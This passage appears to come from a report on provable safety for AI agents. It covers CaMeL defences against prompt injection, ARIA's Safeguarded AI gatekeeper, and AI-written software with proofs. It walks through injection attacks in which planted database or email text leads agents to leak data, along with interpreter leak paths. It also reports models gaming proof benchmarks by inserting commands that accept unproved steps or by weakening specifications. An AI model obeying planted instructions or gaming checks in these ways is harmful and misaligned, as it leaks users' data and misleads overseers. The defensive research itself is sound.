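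CaMeL's structure itself makes some tasks harder to complete. The planning model must write the whole program before any data is read, so it cannot add a step when a file turns out to be missing or an email refers to another document. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data-flow rules on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planning models may reduce this loss further.

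### Leaks in the interpreter

The original CaMeL came with an argument for its security but no formal proof. Garby and colleagues found two ways to get secrets past its interpreter. One involves a program like this:

1. *rich* = true and *tmp* = true
2. if the account balance is above 10,000, *tmp* = false
3. if *tmp* is true, *rich* = false
4. if *rich* is true, send an email to an outsider

With a high balance, line 2 changes *tmp*, and the interpreter tags it as secret. Line 3 then does nothing, so *rich* stays true and untagged. The interpreter allows the email, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high. With a low balance, *rich* becomes false and no email is sent. The interpreter misses this leak because it tags only values that the program changes, and *rich* carries information about the balance even when it is unchanged.

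The other leak comes from the loop that restarts a failed program. Whether a rule blocked the program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and because the loop runs outside the part that tracks data, repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. A planning model that sees only an honest user's request is unlikely to write such programs, but a guarantee has to cover every program the interpreter accepts.

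### Proofs about successors

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove a theorem about it. If two situations differ only in data that an observer may not see, everything the observer can see has the same probability in both, except for whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language that does not use an explicit exception, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. It describes the same interpreter that calls the model, so no separate, unproved version is in use.

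An agent written in this language completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, so the comparison is not quite even. Its programs can also contain endorsements, which are explicit exceptions that let an untrusted value through. Without endorsements, completed runs with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30. Both successful attacks used an endorsement after the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file.

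Dongol instead used the proof assistant Isabelle to compare an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary agent would not also reveal. This definition allows an agent to send out Alice's calendar if that is its job. A simplified version of CaMeL meets the definition no matter how the reading model behaves, but only because its rule blocks every reply that contains private data, including legitimate ones.

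The same rule fails if private data determines which of two harmless messages the program sends. Suppose the reading model sees both the user's private notes and an attacker's email that tells it to answer "yes" if the notes mention a merger. The program sends the attacker a 1 for "yes" and a 0 for "no". Neither number is private, so the rule allows both, and the attacker learns whether the notes mention a merger. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol left that mode for future work.

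These proofs depend on how an operator installs the system. The model must be able to reach tools only through the software that checks the rules. An attacker must not be able to see which requests that software refuses, and displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't count as a trusted source.

### Agents that call other agents

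A guarantee for each agent does not automatically cover a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned tasks to both. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but someone had planted text in the database with an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user and added the email to its program.

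Their solution gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and the interpreter stops data from entering the instruction channel. In 949 attacked runs for each of five models, the attacks' average success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of its general security because entrants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

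### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees limits on which tools an agent can call and which data can reach them, but it doesn't guarantee that the reading model's answer is true. An email can still cause a false summary, even though the interpreter correctly tags that summary as coming from an email.

The plan may also be bad. In some runs by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent could not find data for the dates requested and returned data for other dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct. Rules about sources would not catch that mistake, and they cannot establish what a permitted action will do in the outside world.

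Some requirements concern the order of events, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network before a specialist approves. CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it may detect a missing approval only after hours of work. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the whole program into a finite set of states and check it before it runs. If the check finds a sequence of steps that breaks a rule, it returns that sequence to the planning model, which tries again. The check sometimes rejects a safe program because it treats a loop as able to repeat any number of times. *SPA* (2026) applies similar data-flow control to agents that keep information from one request to the next.

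### Products in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft added a related system, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES labels all content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through every tool call. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. They are meant to stop attacks in which a stranger posts instructions in a public project for the assistant to copy material from a private one. FIDES leaves some gaps to remain usable. According to Garby and colleagues, it does not track secrets that affect which branch of a program runs.

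Google says that CaMeL partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, a safeguard in its Chrome browser. The critic is a separate model that receives only a description of each proposed action, not the text of the web page, and can veto the action. Because a model makes these decisions, they lack the guarantee that a fixed rule would give.

### Who would write the rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility for the security of agents among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, the hosts of outside services, tool providers and users. Each of them knows something needed to write the rules. For example, a bank knows that the recipient of a payment is more sensitive than its description, an employer knows who may read the budget, and only the user knows whether to trust a particular invoice.

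Asking the user every time is not a good substitute for rules because, as Li and colleagues point out, people accept the vast majority of permission requests. When approval is necessary, Dongol recommends that the user approve the exact message and recipient. If the user approves only the use of email, an attacker's message can use up the approval before the intended message is sent.

A consortium could realistically write the parts that are the same everywhere. The most useful would be a public list of common tools, showing whether each tool's output is trustworthy and which of its inputs an attacker would want to change. It could also add default rules for frequent actions such as paying, deleting and sharing. *CaMeLoT* already gives each of its rules an author, a date and a severity level, in a format modelled on an open one that security teams use to share rules for detecting attacks.

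Shared reference software also looks achievable, because small teams have built most of the pieces. Garby and two colleagues built a working interpreter and wrote machine-checked proofs. Dongol used Claude to help write about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs, all of which Isabelle checked. A consortium could pay to support ordinary programming languages, maintain the code and hire people to attack it, which research groups rarely do. It could start immediately, without any AI company's permission.

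A shared rule can require every recipient to be on a document's list of readers, but each organisation would still have to keep its own lists accurate.

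## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and its proof-checking gatekeeper

CaMeL limits which actions an agent can take, but proving a limit on physical harm also requires a model of the outside world. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build tools for such proofs in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after checking a proof that the system would stay within agreed limits. ARIA has since cancelled the work to build and test a complete gatekeeper, and now concentrates on general proof tools and secure software.

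### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors described the general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of the others.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It issues a certificate, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check.

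The world model makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes, such as a collision, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs covered only a network's advice. The framework doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself, as long as the verifier can show that the system or its output meets the specification.

Each part can be weak or strong, and the paper ranks the possibilities. The table gives three examples for each part, with their levels.

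| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proven consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 6: hand-written rules for safety in general |
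| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A single system can mix levels, for instance with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The looser model can list a range of possible behaviour without giving probabilities, but the proof must then hold for everything in that range.

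The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed using frontier models for most of the work. Some would help scientists and engineers write the world model and specification, and people would review every change. Others would search for proofs, which a small, formally verified program would check. A special training process would turn another frontier model into an easy-to-verify controller.

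### An electricity grid

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's suggested applications. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together.

The world model covers the generators, batteries and power lines, how they respond to instructions, and how much demand and the weather can change. The specification limits the harm that the controller causes. In Dalrymple's thesis it has this form:

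P(someone is harmed with the controller, but would not have been if it had done nothing) < 10<sup>−4</sup>.

A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count. A controller that never acts meets this specification, so the developers also have to specify how well the controller must do its job.

The verifier needs an argument that covers every course of events the model allows. Suppose the controller tries to keep the grid's frequency at a target value. At each step it at least halves the gap between the two, and then a disturbance changes the gap by up to 0.05 hertz. If the gap is at most 0.1 hertz now, after the next step it is at most

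0.1/2 + 0.05 = 0.1.

The gap therefore never exceeds 0.1 hertz, however long the grid runs. An argument like this, showing that a system can never leave a safe region, is called a barrier certificate. Finding one for a real grid controlled by a neural network may take an enormous search, but checking it takes far less work.

Larger disturbances might occur occasionally. If, under the model, the chance of one during the period covered is at most 6 in 100,000 and the chance of an equipment failure is at most 3 in 100,000, the chance of either is at most 9 in 100,000. This is below the limit of 10 in 100,000, even if every such event harms someone. The bound has to hold for every starting condition in an agreed range.

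The operator deploys the controller only if the verifier finds a proof that it meets the specification. If the verifier finds a case where the controller violates the specification, developers can add it to the training data and try again.

A gatekeeper can also check actions while the system runs, allowing each one only if it can prove that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. Suppose the backup controller responds to a shortfall by starting a gas generator, which takes 20 minutes, and a battery covers up to 15 megawatts in the meantime. The battery then needs 15 × 1/3 = 5 megawatt-hours. If it holds 10 and the main controller proposes to sell 6, only 4 would remain, so the gatekeeper blocks the sale and hands control to the backup controller, which the previous check showed could recover. The gatekeeper does the same if the proof takes too long,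 so a failed search for a proof can lose money but doesn't make the grid less safe.

### The plan and its strategic purpose

The first thesis divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA (2024) had set aside £5.4 million for this first phase and planned a second phase of £8.4 million. One project, *ARIA SAGEflex*, concerns groups of learning controllers that adjust electricity use and storage. Grid operators have not adopted such controllers because the controllers lack safety guarantees, so proving them safe could have immediate commercial value.

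The largest award was to be £18 million for machine learning. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a UK non-profit with world-class computer security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, when the application teams were due to deliver working products or pilots.

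Dalrymple's much larger purpose was to convince enough governments and companies that gatekeepers could work. They might then agree to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. Dalrymple thought such an agreement possible if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems still delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

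The thesis supports this with a simple game between two developers. A score of 0 means a catastrophic accident, and 1 means winning the race with unrestricted AI and having no accident. The table gives each developer's expected score.

| Own choice | Other developer uses gatekeepers | Other developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Use gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Do without | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best to use gatekeepers if it expects the other to use them, and to go without if it expects the other to go without. Both outcomes are stable, so reaching the better one, in which both use gatekeepers, requires each developer to trust that the other will.

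The numbers are based on restrictions that last ten years, a 50% chance of an accident without gatekeepers and a 0.6% chance with them. If developers put the risk without gatekeepers below about 34% and the other assumptions stay the same, going without them becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. An agreement would therefore depend on shared beliefs about the danger as well as on working technology.

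### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection for the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he had expected. A special team to develop the machine-learning part now seemed much less valuable to him, since ordinary models would probably soon have many of the required abilities. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

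Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director in 2026, published a second thesis that May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. The pace of AI progress led ARIA to move the £18 million to the tools. Timely international consensus on using gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient to AI-related threats.

ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems such as grids. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency explains that the original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events proved this wrong. Dalrymple's game had only two players, and an agreement is much harder to sustain if anyone can obtain a powerful model and run it without a gatekeeper.

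The cancellations are weak evidence about whether the technical idea works. No team received the machine-learning award, so nobody in the programme has tested whether frontier models can be trained into certified controllers that outperform existing ones on a real grid. Rapid progress in AI may make this easier than it looked in 2024, because better models can write more of the mathematics. The change is stronger evidence against the strategic aim, since it means the programme's own leaders no longer expect agreement on gatekeepers to come in time. A gatekeeper could still make a grid's own controller safer, but it would not protect the grid from an attacker using someone else's unrestricted AI. Spending on defence is a reasonable response to that threat.

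A consortium could still fund the missing experiment. The two cancelled awards would have cost £26.4 million together, far less than the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. Even a successful experiment would not bring about the international agreement, although states that already share a project might find it easier to reach one.

### What the programme funds now

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its second thesis has two parts, tools and applications. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model, the 1970 theory behind modern databases. Existing proof software was designed for people. The new software would check many proofs in parallel, store them in a form that agents can search directly, and let each agent work on its own copy.

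Mathematicians are developing the underlying language. In August 2026 the theory page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed. Together, the projects are meant to produce a definition of the language about as long as a dissertation. The language has to describe very different things, such as the on/off decisions of a computer, the continuous flow of power and the uncertainty of the weather, so that engineers can combine them in one proof.

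The applications now start with cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose parts increasingly connect over the public internet. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can resist determined attackers.

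ARIA's call for these projects describes a flaw in one of the world's most secure operating systems that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. ARIA expects AI to make such flaws much easier to find and exploit. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a follow-up call offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. These attacks are a useful check because they can exploit whatever the proof's assumptions leave out.

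The results so far are mostly preparation. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies on tools. The ARIA page mentions no controller in operation with a proven limit on harm. The cybersecurity projects are too recent to judge. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which sets out ARIA's case for them, leaves open whether AI-assisted proof can secure industrial software fast enough to matter.

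### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to the original plan is that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but this did not rule out a faulty transistor or guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

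The frequency example has the same weakness. If disturbances can reach 0.06 hertz instead of the assumed 0.05, the gap can grow to almost 0.12 hertz. Every step of the certificate is still correct, but the grid can leave the range that the certificate was supposed to guarantee.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests including such errors in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proven in the model holds in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

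(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. Even if *ε* is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 90% probability of safety for the year. The remaining 10% is a thousand times the harm limit of 10<sup>−4</sup>. For a single day, or 288 steps, the allowance for error falls to about 0.03%, still nearly three times the limit. These figures are pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But a model has to be very accurate to support a very small bound on harm, and nobody has an obvious way to measure *ε*.

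The engineers could respond by allowing for larger disturbances in the model. If they allow for disturbances of up to 0.08 hertz, the same argument guarantees a gap of at most 0.16. This guarantee covers more situations, but its limit is looser. To restore the old limit, the operator would need a stronger controller or more reserve power.

Another safeguard is to keep checking the model while the system runs. If a monitor measures a disturbance larger than the model allows, it can switch to the backup controller, which should depend on weaker assumptions than the main one. The operator can also limit each approval to a short period and require a new proof for the next. Monitoring works best when problems develop slowly enough for the backup controller to respond. It can't undo a harmful action that looked normal when the system took it.

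In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) sets out a research proposal for AI agents that continually compare their world model with reality and adjust how far they trust their own guarantees. For example, a delivery robot in a warehouse might discover a shortcut that its model rates as safe. If the robot has rarely been there, the model may not include the forklifts that use the route, so the verifier should mark it as uncertified. Delgrange notes that current methods for verifying systems as they learn need an accurate model in advance, require exact knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or fail on large problems.

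The most convincing reply is to choose narrow applications. Dalrymple's criteria favour areas that scientists already understand, where engineers can take good measurements, small errors do not quickly grow into large ones, and there is an existing controller to compare with. A power grid comes much closer to meeting these criteria than a conversation with a chatbot.

The paper also argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, an accurate model of the relevant part of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but the model might exist only as billions of weights that nobody can audit, and the paper accepts that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. Its other general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but making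 them explicit is an advantage over testing, where they are often unstated.

### When nobody can specify the harm

A grid operator can define a blackout in terms of voltage, frequency and time, but harm to a person is much harder to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can instead use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system may then reduce complaints without reducing harm.

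Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise considers such models far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

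A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was narrower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of a body. Another example in the same paper would require a system to show that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against that version but weak against the list, although the list would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

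Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start. An untrusted AI could then propose a design and a proof, and people would use the design only if the proof passed. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour but saw no way to extend it to the program's effects on everything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program could reach.

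This difference helps explain why cybersecurity is a more manageable application than general safety. Engineers can specify that a firewall blocks certain traffic without defining harm to humanity. They still have to decide what to block, and Ammann expects such decisions to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs. The second thesis therefore includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions in a specification, and research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks.

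### Matching the proof to the machine

The framework appealed partly because it could support international agreements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* compares certificates to nuclear treaty verification, since rival states could check the same proof without trusting each other. Dickson objects that the proof can't show that the machine in front of an inspector is the one it describes, because someone might have changed a circuit or hidden a back door. A person using a chatbot over the internet is even less able to tell which system is answering.

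Ammann acknowledges that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in use. Possible aids include secure hardware, records of where each component came from, and cryptographic methods that let someone check a claim without seeing confidential details. Ammann says these methods still need to be adapted to the task. Until then, members of a consortium would need inspectors with access to one another's hardware and software, even if every member accepted the mathematics.

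## Having AI write software that carries its own proof

Unlike ARIA's gatekeeper, a proof about a computer program doesn't need a mathematical model of the physical world, because the rules of the programming language already define what the program does. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed leaving neural networks unverified and having them write ordinary programs instead. Each program would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and people would run it only after a small proof checker had accepted the proof.

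The work has four steps: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the program and proving it correct. AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. People would write the proof checker without AI. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so the checker can be very small. The checker for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines.

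The idea of attaching a proof to a program goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis on "proof-carrying code". Tegmark and Omohundro extend it by proposing to replace neural networks with such programs. In their view, networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights in tiny steps, which is impossible with lines of code, but once a network has found a good method, an ordinary program could carry it out just as fast.

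### Why nobody has to trust the author

Suppose a bank wants a program that moves *x* pounds from an account with balance *a* to one with balance *b*, where all three are whole numbers and none is negative. The specification says that the new balances *a*′ and *b*′ must satisfy

*a*′ + *b*′ = *a* + *b*, *a*′ ≥ 0 and *b*′ ≥ 0.

An AI system submits this program: if *x* ≤ *a*, the new balances are *a* − *x* and *b* + *x*, and otherwise nothing changes. The proof has two cases. In the first, (*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*) = *a* + *b*, and *a* − *x* is not negative because *x* ≤ *a*. In the second, the balances stay the same, so they still meet the specification.

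Now suppose the AI system is malicious and adds a line that credits the second account with an extra million pounds whenever *x* is exactly 4,417. Testers would probably miss it, since they would have to try that exact amount. But a proof would have to show that *a* + *b* + 1,000,000 = *a* + *b*. No valid steps lead to a false statement, so the checker rejects every proof the system could submit, however clever the system is.

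Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, and a violation may also be too hard to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that people can produce them.

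### Verified software before AI could help

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what all the other software can do. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and that its proof has about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The team spent another nine improving its proof tools. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof alone cost about $220 per line of C.

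The team proved that the code does what its specification requires in every case, enforces the rules on which programs can access what, and can keep two parts of a system completely separate. The kernel remained fast, taking 227 processor cycles for its standard message-passing operation, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such software against attackers in its HACMS programme. A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks with a small quadcopter and all its source code, and took control of it in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it had certain properties, such as ignoring any message without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks with the new version and could not break in.

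The next test included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two compartments, one for the critical software and one for ordinary, unverified software. The red team had full control of the unverified compartment from the start but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

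HACMS therefore made a whole vehicle much safer by verifying only part of its software. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because a consortium could start with the components that protect everything else. But the tests excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The researchers found it easier to develop a program and its proof together than to verify an existing program, which is an advantage for AI systems that write both.

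### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues call this "vericoding". Their 2025 benchmark has 12,504 specifications, most of which require a program of under 100 lines. One is for a program that adds two binary numbers written as lists of zeros and ones. The model received only the formal specification and had to write both the program and the proof. If the checker rejected them, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

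The researchers tested nine models in three languages. The headline success rates count a task as solved if any of the nine solved it, so the best single model scored lower.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, which finds many proof steps automatically | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
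| Lean, in which the author guides the proof | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The researchers also had to screen for cheating. A model could insert a command that makes Lean accept an unproved step, or replace the specification with one that is always true. The specification therefore must be stored where the model cannot edit it.

A year later, AI models could solve many more of the Lean tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of them. With reasoning switched off and five attempts, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason, search Lean's library of theorems and build on its earlier attempts. It solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model, at a total cost of about $65, and 95.0% within 50 calls. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0%, so the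 improvement came from the model's ability as well as the better set-up.

### Famous theorems

By the end of 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond short exercises. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

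In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

A model that can settle such questions can probably handle most of the reasoning in a proof about software. But mathematicians had agreed for decades on what these two problems meant, while each new piece of software usually needs its own specification. Someone has to check that specification, even if AI writes the proof. Some work in mathematics is already divided this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote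 them in Lean, while the human author chose the questions and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

### Real software in 2026

Cryptography was among the first uses because published standards already define what the code should calculate. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how its engineers turn a standard into a formal specification and then prove that the Rust code meets it. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for such code, at an estimated few dollars per line of Rust. This is perhaps a fiftieth of the rough cost per line for seL4, though an operating system is harder to specify than a cryptographic algorithm.

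*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes another project, in which AI agents moved the whole CompCert compiler and its proof to Lean in six weeks. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy had spent three person-years building CompCert and proving that its translations keep the meaning of the original code. The agents' task was easier because they had an existing proof to follow.

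The most ambitious result concerns Signal, the messaging app. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks and went as follows:

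1. Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
2. AI agents wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.
3. Other agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to look at again.

The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, which is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to rule out real bugs.

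The proofs cover how two people first agree on secret keys and how the app keeps changing those keys so that an attacker who briefly gets into a phone cannot read everything sent before and after. They apply to one compiled version of libsignal, the code library that does this work. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the result does not cover the whole app or every phone, and it assumes that the basic cryptographic components work. Readers must also trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. DeepMind's announcement puts the proof at over three million lines and Libnanews puts it at about 6.5 million, but nobody has to read those lines because Lean checks them.

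DeepMind has not disclosed how much it cost to verify part of the Signal protocol, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the project faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the protocol and its Rust code. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, runs it with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation (Lean FRO, 2026). Tegmark said in 2025 that Signal would become the first formally verified messaging app. The app's cryptographic core is now close to being formally verified, but the rest of the app is not.

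### The specification becomes the hard part

The bank's specification has a serious gap because it doesn't require the first balance to fall by exactly *x* when *x* ≤ *a*. A malicious program could move the entire balance *a* to the second account whenever *x* is 4,417. The total would stay the same and neither balance would be negative, so the proof would still succeed. A proof would also succeed for a program that never moves any money.

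In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A proof can establish that a program does one or the other, but only the user knows which is right.

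Some of the checking can be automatic. Lahiri describes a method that takes examples of correct results, alters them and counts how many of the altered results the specification rejects. Suppose the bank's accounts hold £100 and £50 and a customer transfers £30. The correct result is £70 and £80. If the method changes this to £0 and £150, the bank's specification still accepts it, which reveals the gap. In one case the method found that an empty list satisfied a specification that expert reviewers had rated strong.

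AI can also ask the user what a program should do. A system called TiCoder finds inputs for which several possible programs give different answers, and asks which answer is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, they correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with its help, up from 40%. Most of this evidence comes from short exercises. Lahiri lists larger systems, changes to existing code and better ways of measuring specifications among the unsolved problems.

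It can be hard to specify what makes software secure. Experts needed many lines to define what "secure" means for Signal's keys. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a system could meet that specification and still let in someone who has stolen a password.

### Compilers, hardware and surrounding code

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler translating that code correctly. The seL4 team removed this dependence by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code, and DeepMind did so by starting from the compiled version of libsignal. A third solution is to use a verified compiler, though only its verified parts deserve full trust. John Regehr's team tested compilers with random programs and found errors even in the verified compiler CompCert, but these were in an unverified part and in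 the description of the hardware. The team found no wrong translations in the verified middle part after about six processor-years of testing.

Every such proof depends on a description of the processor, which a real chip may not match. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a tiny component in a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. They want hardware with its own proofs and tamper sensors, but such hardware is much less developed than verified software.

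The unverified code around a verified component can also fail. Symbolic Software (2026) lists several such flaws in cryptographic software. In one, a counter that numbers encrypted messages holds only 32 binary digits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it silently returns to zero. The software then reuses numbers, which can let an attacker forge messages. The bank's program could have a similar fault, because its proof treats balances as whole numbers of any size, but a computer stores them in limited space.

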